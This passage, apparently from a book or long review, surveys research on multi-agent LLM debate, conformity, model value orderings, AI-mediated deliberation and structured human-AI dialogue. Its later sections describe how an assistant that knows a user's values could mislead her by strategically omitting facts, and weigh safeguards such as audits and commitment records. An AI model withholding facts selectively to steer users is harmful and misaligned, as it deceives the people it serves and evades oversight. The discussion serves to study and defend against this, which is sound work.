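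Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models judge 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used the disputes that had most divided the forum's commenters. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each dispute, a model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information, and it had to explain its verdict. The instructions put finding the correct verdict first and told the models not to change their verdict just to reach agreement.

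Under the first protocol, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation, then answered again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
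| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The first three figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

The last column makes the contrast look smaller than it is, because it covers all 1,000 disputes, including those where the models agreed at once. When Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at first, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9%. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of 464 disputes.

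GPT-4.1 also sided with the narrator unusually often at the start, in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two models. If one model in a group has a strong leaning and rarely changes its verdict, the group may end up sharing that leaning, whether or not that model's arguments are better.

### Speaking in turn

Under the second protocol, the models spoke in turn, so the second read the first's response before giving its own verdict. GPT-4.1 now behaved quite differently. When it spoke after Claude, the debate ended in agreement within one round nearly 90% of the time. When it spoke before Claude, this happened only 40% of the time, less than their 66% agreement rate when neither saw the other's answer. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict apparently made Claude more likely to disagree with it. Gemini agreed with whichever model had spoken before it in about 90% of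 disputes.

With three speakers, almost every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group sided with the narrator in more than 70% of disputes. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate two tendencies behind these results. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to give a verdict that others have already given. They estimate both with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict a score:

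> score of a verdict = the model's general leaning towards it + the dispute's general pull towards it + inertia, if the model gave it last round + conformity × the number of times it has already come up

There are two conformity terms, one for verdicts from earlier rounds and one for verdicts from earlier in the same round. The higher a verdict's score, the more likely the model is to give it. The table shows the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

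| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise have a 50% chance of giving some verdict. That chance rises to 89% if it gave the same verdict in the previous round, or to 90% if instead one earlier speaker in the current round has just given it. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to keep its verdict when it answers before seeing anyone else's, but to adopt another speaker's verdict when it sees that first.

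A model can have high inertia without being stubborn. The term for the dispute is the same for every model, so if GPT-4.1 has a firm view of one particular case, the estimate of its inertia includes that too. Not all models conform to the previous speaker. In separate tests by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but a verdict given earlier in the round roughly halved its odds of giving the same one.

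When the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often, GPT-4.1 most of all, but they didn't agree more often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that newer models that reason at length before answering have since replaced these three, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. They do show that the same model can seem firm or easily swayed depending on the protocol.

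### Do the models come to share values?

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the values cited in each model's explanations, choosing up to five per explanation from a list of 48 that includes personal autonomy, honest communication and empathy. The overlap between two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number that appear in either. If each has five values and they share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

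This overlap rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, but by only 6% to 17% in those that never reached agreement. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited values that GPT-4.1 had introduced, such as personal autonomy, while GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy.

The overlap may have risen because the models agreed on verdicts, not because they persuaded each other about what mattered. A model that switches verdicts for any reason has to justify the new one, and it can draw justifications from the other model's explanation. One of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiments gives some support to this account. When they told the models to emphasise empathy, the models cited it 20% to 40% more, but the pattern of agreement and revision hardly changed.

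Two sides can also cite the same values but rank them differently. In the tax dispute, both sides cite equality and enterprise and still disagree. A model that begins to mention autonomy may still rank empathy above it, and the overlap measure would miss this. The labels are also rough. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations again, its two sets of values had an overlap of only 0.64.

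### Giving each side a persona

Researchers who want models with different values can assign them personas. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models played these personas and judged 131 relationship disputes from Reddit on a scale from 1 (blame the poster) to 5 (blame the others). Pairs of personas that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds.

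Ideology and personality affected the verdicts most, and social class had no significant effect. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. When the models rated the importance of moral values, conservative personas favoured loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberal ones favoured care and fairness. The results were similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, but noticeably different for Qwen3-235B.

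Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones took longer and agreed less often. Open and agreeable personas also agreed more often than their opposites. That could mean they were persuasive or that they gave in easily, so Liu and colleagues also measured how often the verdict both sides agreed on was the one the persona had started with. Personas low in openness and agreeableness tended to score higher on this measure.

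These differences resemble findings about people, as one would expect from models trained on text about people. They show how a model plays an authoritarian or an agreeable person, and such a role is much vaguer than a value ordering. But roles reliably change which values a model favours. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models faced conflicts involving ten values. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the model favoured the value most when its persona supported it, less with no persona, and least when its persona supported the competing value.

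Opposed personas can also serve as training material. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained the model Qwen3-14B on 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of conflicting personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. The model played one persona and a frozen copy of it played the other. Training worked as follows:

1. The two copies looked for a solution that took account of both personas, for up to seven rounds.
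2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether they had agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they had, it scored the final answer from 0 to 5 for how well it supported people's knowledge, well-being, power to act and capacity to grow. If they had not, the score was 0.
4. After eight attempts at the same dilemma, training made the kinds of dialogue that had scored above average more likely.

The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. On 100 new conflicts, a judge model preferred the trained model's solutions to the original's in 57% or 63% of decided comparisons, depending on how the models generated text.

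The dialogues are closer to deliberation or negotiation than to persuasion, because each side has to accommodate the other from the start. The training also penalises every failure to agree, even when no plan would have served both personas. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may be premature compromise, and their results support this concern. A version of the model trained without negotiation also agreed faster than the original, in 1.7 rounds instead of 2.1, but the judge preferred its solutions only about 40% of the time.

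Changing the protocol alone can affect agreement much more than this training did. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents represented different stakeholders in ethical dilemmas. With a fixed list of actions and three rounds of debate, only 6% of debates ended in full agreement. When the agents instead received a draft compromise, none rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change. The researchers then merged these changes into one proposal and asked the agents to accept or reject it, and 78 of 82 debates ended in full agreement. Because the agents were voting on a better proposal, they could agree without changing their minds about the original options.

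### Does a model have a value ordering?

One can look for a language model's value ordering by asking which values matter more, or by inferring it from what the model chooses.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, measured models' stated and revealed orderings of 16 values. They found the stated ordering by asking models to choose between two values at a time, using five wordings of the question. They found the revealed ordering from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas where each action served different values. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has exaggerated the results of an experimental drug. Reporting this serves truthfulness, while staying silent protects dying children who depend on the drug. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and the values are ranked from these wins much as chess players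 are ranked from match results.

The value ranking each model gave when asked had almost nothing in common with the ranking implied by its choices. The correlation between the two was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but it came first in the ranking implied by their choices.

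Chiu and colleagues found that the revealed ordering was more consistent across five kinds of setting than the stated ordering was across the five wordings. The revealed ordering also helps explain some disagreements between models. In one dilemma, an AI teacher is told to grade only the technical quality of an essay that contains a coded cry for help about the student's home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which rank care among their top three values, reported the cry for help, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rank care tenth and eleventh, did not.

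But this method always yields a complete ranking, even for a model that has no preference between many of the values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 24 models and let them answer "equal" or "depends". When asked about values in the abstract, the models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. With those answers left out, the stated orderings predicted forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained.

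This suggests that models have firm preferences between some values and none between many others. Like an agent in Bench-Capon's framework, a model that has not ranked two values may find opposite conclusions equally defensible. Which conclusion it reaches must then depend on something other than its values, perhaps on who spoke first.

Giving a model an explicit value ordering doesn't reliably make its choices follow that ordering. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions, many models, including all those in the Claude family, made choices that matched the ranking less closely than before. Models evidently find it easier to follow a persona that favours one value than a ranking of sixteen values.

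The preferences that models express can depend on how the choices are presented. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 30 sets of choices between moral principles. In 26 of the sets, changing only the order of presentation changed either the ranking or whether and how the choices violated a consistent ranking. The most stable model, GPT-5.2, gave consistent results in three of its six sets, while three of the other models gave none.

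Wording can matter as much as order. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant that springs a leak, but its instructions say to wait for approval. They wrote each case in five ways that kept every morally relevant fact. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one case changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points, and for one model the change reached 99 points. Some models behaved consistently across wordings in one job, but this didn't predict consistency in another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told a bank's customer how the bank would use their data, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed the instruction to send the customer a link.

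*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found more stable values. It had models rank 50 outcomes in five contexts, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.96. Although 61% of the outcomes changed rank in at least one context, the high correlation implies that most of these changes were small. Part of the correlation comes from easy comparisons, such as between saving a life and receiving money. Contested disputes usually involve values that are ranked close together, so a small shift is enough to reverse the verdict.

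The blame verdicts have the same weakness. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made small edits to disputes from the same forum, and models changed 7.5% of their verdicts, about what one would expect from asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Training can make verdicts steadier without making them more independent of who tells the story. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on moral argument reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%, but the model still sided with whoever told the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before.

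### What moves a model to agree?

Reasons account for some of the agreement between models, but probably less than a reader of the transcripts would think. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and looked at 5,200 answers to questions on which the copies disagreed. When they asked the model to reconsider without showing it the other copies' answers, it changed 37% of its own. Of the 3,277 answers it kept, it switched 960 to another copy's answer after seeing only what the others had chosen, and a further 487 only after seeing their reasoning as well. On these factual questions, then, seeing the other answers alone changed the model's answer about twice as often as adding the reasoning did.

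Reasons may have more influence when the question is about values. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, each in debates between three copies of itself. It measured how far one copy's message pulled another towards the sender's answer when the message contained only the answer or only the reasoning. On questions about values, the reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the two pulls combined. This is probably an overestimate, because an argument usually reveals its conclusion even without its final line.

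Batra and colleagues also interrupted models that were about to change their answer, just after the models had read the other copies' messages and before they had written anything. In 49% to 65% of these cases, the model had already switched to the new answer, compared with 13% to 35% when models reconsidered alone. Much of the explanation a model writes after changing its answer therefore seems to justify a choice it had already made. If the models in the Reddit debates worked the same way, the values they cited after switching are weak evidence of why they switched.

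A model's answer can also depend on who it thinks is speaking. Batra and colleagues relabelled another copy's message as the model's own earlier opinion, without changing the argument's wording. This raised the odds that the model would choose that answer over its rival by a factor of between 2.1 and 3.7. The order effects in the Reddit debates are also hard to explain in terms of reasons, because Claude and GPT-4.1 were considering the same dispute whichever spoke first.

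In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models showed little conformity of this kind, but they were also rarely persuaded. Committees of two or three models, drawn from three versions of GPT-5.6 and two models from other developers, discussed 50 questions of opinion. Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to be hostile. Yet models ended the debate with their original answer in 92% to 97% of cases. Many had nothing to change because they had agreed from the start, but when one model was secretly told to oppose another, the other changed its answer only slightly more often (7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction).

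When models did change their views, it was mostly after accepting an objection. In Qian's example, the objection was about how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the model had not considered. Models rarely accepted objections, and Qian suggests this is because they all had the same prompt and much the same knowledge. Murphy and colleagues' simulated agents had the same difficulty when they started with identical arguments.

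## What do these dialogues mean for people deliberating with AI?

Language models can now take part in the kind of rule-governed dialogue that Prakken described. Robinson and colleagues had models and people debate under a version of his protocol on a platform called PERSUASIO, and compared who sounded persuasive with who won.

### Sounding persuasive and winning

The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model ran in three ways: alone, as a team of specialised agents that drafted and selected replies, and as a team that could search a database of political arguments. They held 192 debates about the government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students. Each debater argued an assigned left-wing or right-wing position, and the students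 didn't know whether their opponent was a person.

A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. A debate was a draw if it reached 40 turns. If a student took part, it was also a draw if it reached 30 minutes. Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers read pairs of short excerpts and judged which of two speakers on the same political side was more persuasive. Robinson and colleagues turned the debate results and the crowd's judgements into two rankings.

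| Debater | Rank by crowd | Rank by formal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The crowd ranked all nine model configurations above every student. In the ranking by formal outcome, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives the number as six, but its table shows five.) Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' fluency hides weaker reasoning.

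In the table, the models did better than the students overall, though the best students could compete with them. The models' average rank by formal outcome was 8, compared with about 14 for the students, and students took all of the bottom eight places.

It's also doubtful that the formal outcome measures reasoning. Each model judged whether its own words amounted to a concession, and no independent judge decided who had won, so a debater could avoid defeat by never conceding, however weak its arguments. The teams' instructions described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

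The sample was also small. Students took part in only 48 debates, fewer than five each on average, and Mistral Medium alone, which came second, never faced a student. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. They used a single topic, and their models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models might do better or worse.

The study also did not model value orderings. The debaters defended assigned positions, so a concession doesn't show that the winning argument suited anyone's values. We also can't tell whether a debater who refused to concede rejected a premise or ranked the values differently.

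### The case for structured dialogue

Advocates of structured dialogue want people and AI systems to make that difference explicit. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes replacing persuasion with inquiry, in which a person and a model work out an answer together.

In one of their examples, a person proposes making abortion illegal. The model asks why, and the person appeals to the right to life. When the model raises a woman's right to choose, the person replies that the right to life takes precedence. Bench-Capon's game would not require the person to defend this ranking, but here the model asks for a reason, and the person's claim is suspended until they give one. The model might also ask about the death penalty. If the person supports it, they may want to restate their principle so that it excludes people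 who have killed.

The model's role is to help the person explore the question without pushing them towards an answer. The example shows how hard that is. When the discussion turns to consequences, the model cites studies that link the right to choose with less poverty and offers articles discussing them, but it cites no studies with opposing findings.

In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil contrasts dialogue with methods that infer people's values from their behaviour. People don't always act as they think they should, and they are often unsure what is right. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and Heylen (2023) also argue for letting users tell a system directly what matters to them.

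The earlier example of the two flats shows another problem with relying on behaviour. Ann, who ranks light first, space second and low rent third, would choose the cheap flat if she had all the facts. Someone who saw only her choice might conclude that she cares most about rent.

Structured dialogue can also make a system's advice easier to challenge. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the work between a language model and a separate program. The model generates arguments, each linked to its source, and marks which ones conflict. The program then works out which arguments can be accepted. For example, the system might recommend a drug because it treats the patient's condition. If a doctor adds that the patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe, the program recalculates and may reverse the recommendation.

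Other designs rely less on a single recommendation. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that present the evidence for and against each option. *OmouAI* (2026) lets a person discuss public policy with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates, and scores their arguments.

People can agree on an action without adopting each other's values, as Black and Atkinson's agents do. If they can't agree, argumentation can show where their values differ "rather than forcing artificial consensus", as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it.

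Most of this is still a research programme. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that checking an AI system's arguments might take longer than working without the system, and that researchers still need to measure how easily people find and correct its mistakes.

### AI as a mediator

An AI system can also help people agree with each other. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

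1. A small group of people each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

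The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

The system predicts how people will rank statements rather than values, so participants can support the same statement for different reasons. But many participants changed their minds during the process, so the study does not show that people agreed while keeping their original views.

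Tessler and colleagues warn that in larger groups, a system that looks for widely acceptable statements may produce bland ones. Participants might also misrepresent their opinions to influence the result, as the expert on the diesel panel could. Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

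The results are less encouraging when a model facilitates a live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed three charities for five minutes, and then each person privately chose how to divide real donations among the charities. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the donations, so participants already had an incentive to agree, which may have left less room for a facilitator to help.

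Most participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it seemed more inclusive, although participation was no more equal with one. The facilitators also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. They may have done so without pursuing preferences of their own, simply by summarising some remarks and leaving out others. This analysis was exploratory, so some of the shifts may be due to chance.

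Models can also join a group as ordinary members. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that a small proportion of AI agents helped groups converge faster without changing what they agreed on. The paper recommends keeping the proportion low where people should keep setting their shared norms themselves. It also warns that a consensus shaped by agents may look the same from outside as one people reached by themselves.

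### What the system can learn and what it can hide

In a dialogue about values, a person may reveal far more than the system does. In Black and Atkinson's picnic example, the listener gives three replies:

| Listener's reply | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Rejects the restaurant's company because the restaurant is far away | Distance outranks company |
| Rejects the nearby picnic because they had one recently | Variety outranks distance |
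| Accepts the picnic because it is cheap | Money outranks variety |

If these are the listener's real reasons, the speaker can rule out all but one of the 24 possible orderings of the listener's values. The listener learns much less about the speaker, whose successful argument appeals to the value it cares about least.

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) proposes a way for systems to build a model of a person from this kind of dialogue. Real people's values are harder to infer than those of the listener in the example, because many people have no clear top concern. Tailoring a message to someone's values also usually makes it only slightly more effective.

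A system could do more harm by using the ordering to decide which facts to leave out. Suppose Ann asks an AI assistant about the two flats, and it knows that one is cheap and the other is spacious, noisy and dark. If it tells her everything, the spacious flat is the better choice only for people who rank space first. If it leaves out the darkness, that flat also looks better to people who rank light first and space second.

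The omission therefore changes the recommendation under only two of the 24 orderings, but Ann's is one of them. An assistant that knew her ordering could leave out the darkness exactly when it mattered. Someone who tested the assistant with a few randomly chosen users could easily miss this.

Ann could ask the assistant what it values, but the answer might not tell her how it will behave. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue the models wrote in 4,941 scenarios and found that the two did not reliably match, even when the models reasoned explicitly about values first. Chiu and colleagues found a similar gap between the orderings that models stated and those that their choices revealed. Such a mismatch need not be deception, because a model may have no stable ordering to report.

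Designers have proposed several safeguards. The formal results help show how far each would protect someone like Ann if she can't inspect the assistant's internal workings.

### Letting the person set the ordering

Vasileiou and colleagues want the person to set the values while the system connects claims to evidence. If Ann ranks all the values and a separate program applies her ranking, the model can't substitute its own. A complete ranking normally determines which arguments are accepted, so anyone with the same arguments and ranking can check the result.

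This guarantee covers only the arguments the program receives. If the model leaves out the argument about darkness, the program will correctly apply Ann's ranking and recommend the wrong flat, and Ann can't correct the omission if she has never seen the argument. The model may also decide which arguments attack each other and which value each one promotes. These choices changed the verdict in the different versions of Hal and Carla's case. Ann can correct a value label she disagrees with.

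If Ann sets her value ordering at the start, the assistant also learns which omissions would matter to her. It would be safer for the assistant to list its arguments before she reveals her ordering. Riley and colleagues' system follows this sequence, although they did not design it to protect against deception. The precaution fails if the assistant already knows Ann's ordering from earlier conversations.

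The program could also try every value ordering and show Ann whether her ranking makes a difference. If a claim is objectively acceptable, meaning acceptable under every ordering, she doesn't need to reveal her values. A missing argument could still overturn that result.

Tessler and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for mediation: showing participants the system's prediction of how they would rank the statements and letting them correct that prediction. This would catch some misunderstandings. Participants would still need assurance that the system uses the corrected rankings, and they would have no say over statements it never drafted.

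### Requiring the system to disclose objections

If the assistant had told Ann about every drawback it knew, she would have chosen the cheap flat. Inquiry dialogues allow this disclosure because a speaker may attack its own proposal, whereas a speaker in a persuasion dialogue normally leaves that to the other side.

Modgil describes a formal result in which a claim wins the dialogue exactly when the parties' public statements justify it, provided the parties play "logically perfectly". This means making every permitted argument that anyone could construct from those statements.

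But nobody can tell from statements about a flat's size, noise and rent that it is dark. So a dialogue in which the assistant never mentions the darkness can meet Modgil's condition and still mislead Ann. The result guarantees only that the conclusion follows from what the parties have said, which may be less than they know.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also consider a stronger guarantee that covers the participants' private beliefs, but it requires them to be honest and to say everything relevant. They think this requirement is reasonable when the participants share a goal, but Ann can't check whether the assistant shares hers. For dialogues in which the parties argue about their preferences, Modgil presents the guarantees only as conjectures, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues still list the proofs as future work.

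A person can get some protection by asking direct questions. If Ann asks whether the flat is dark, the assistant has to admit that it is, refuse to answer or say something false, and she can check a false answer by visiting. But she has to think of the question first. The critical questions that come with the practical argument scheme can help with this, because one of them is whether an action would demote another value.

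*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) automates part of this questioning. One model gives a moral verdict with reasons, and another identifies the kind of argument and writes critical questions to match. The questions can expose gaps that a person might miss, but they can't ensure that the first model answers truthfully.

A second system could also look for objections. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which criticisms written by AI helped people find more flaws in summaries. For Ann, the second system would need its own information about the flats, because it could not discover the darkness using only what the assistant had told her.

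Auditors could also give an assistant a known set of facts and see which ones it tells different users. These users should cover the few value orderings under which leaving out a fact would change the decision. Such tests can reveal that an assistant withholds facts from certain people, but they can't show that it would behave the same way outside the test.

People withhold information from each other too, and a system may be able to draw it out. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people chose between candidates in groups of three whose members knew different facts. A model that facilitated the whole group did best at bringing out the strengths of the right candidate. In half of its groups, at least two members learned all of that candidate's exceptional qualities. Members of its groups also sent about 19% more messages containing specific information than those whose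 facilitator worked with individuals, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Recording commitments

PERSUASIO shows that software can keep a record of each speaker's commitments during an ordinary written debate. A language model classifies each sentence by its type of move and then updates the speaker's record, skipping any commitment already in it.

With such a record, Ann could point out that the assistant had contradicted itself, and an investigator could later see what it had told her. The same rule could apply to values. Only the challenger declares preferences in Bench-Capon's game, but a system that advises people could be required to declare its own too, so that users can hold it to those preferences. An investigator could then compare its conversations to see whether it declared different preferences to different users.

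The record can't show whether the assistant believes what it says. Rakshit and colleagues' findings are a reason to compare a system's declared values with its behaviour. The record also leaves out anything the parties didn't say, so if the assistant never mentions light, it makes no commitment about the darkness, and nothing in the record looks wrong.

If a language model keeps the record, it may also misread a sentence, so participants need to be able to see and correct their own entries. Preferably, someone other than the system's developer would keep the record.

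### Leaving the decision with the person

Vasileiou and colleagues want the doctor to decide how to weigh the system's arguments, and Tessler and colleagues treat the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals that people can reject. In both cases, the system can't act on its conclusion without someone's consent, and people can use information that the system lacks.

People should also be free to reject a proposal without winning the argument. In Bench-Capon's game, a challenger who runs out of replies has to accept the claim. But a person may run out of replies only because the system can produce arguments faster than the person can assess them. Ann should be able to say that she can't answer the assistant's arguments but would still like to see the flat.

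A misleading choice of arguments can influence people even when they have the right to decide. If Ann never hears about the darkness, she will freely choose the wrong flat. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' experiments chose their own final allocations, yet the facilitators still influenced some of them. Participants also reported greater trust in the process under the conditions where the facilitators had this influence.

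How much protection people get from having the final say depends on what they can find out for themselves. Someone renting a flat can visit it before signing the lease and see that it is dark. A patient considering a treatment can't check for side effects in the same way, and needs a doctor or another source that doesn't get its information from the system.
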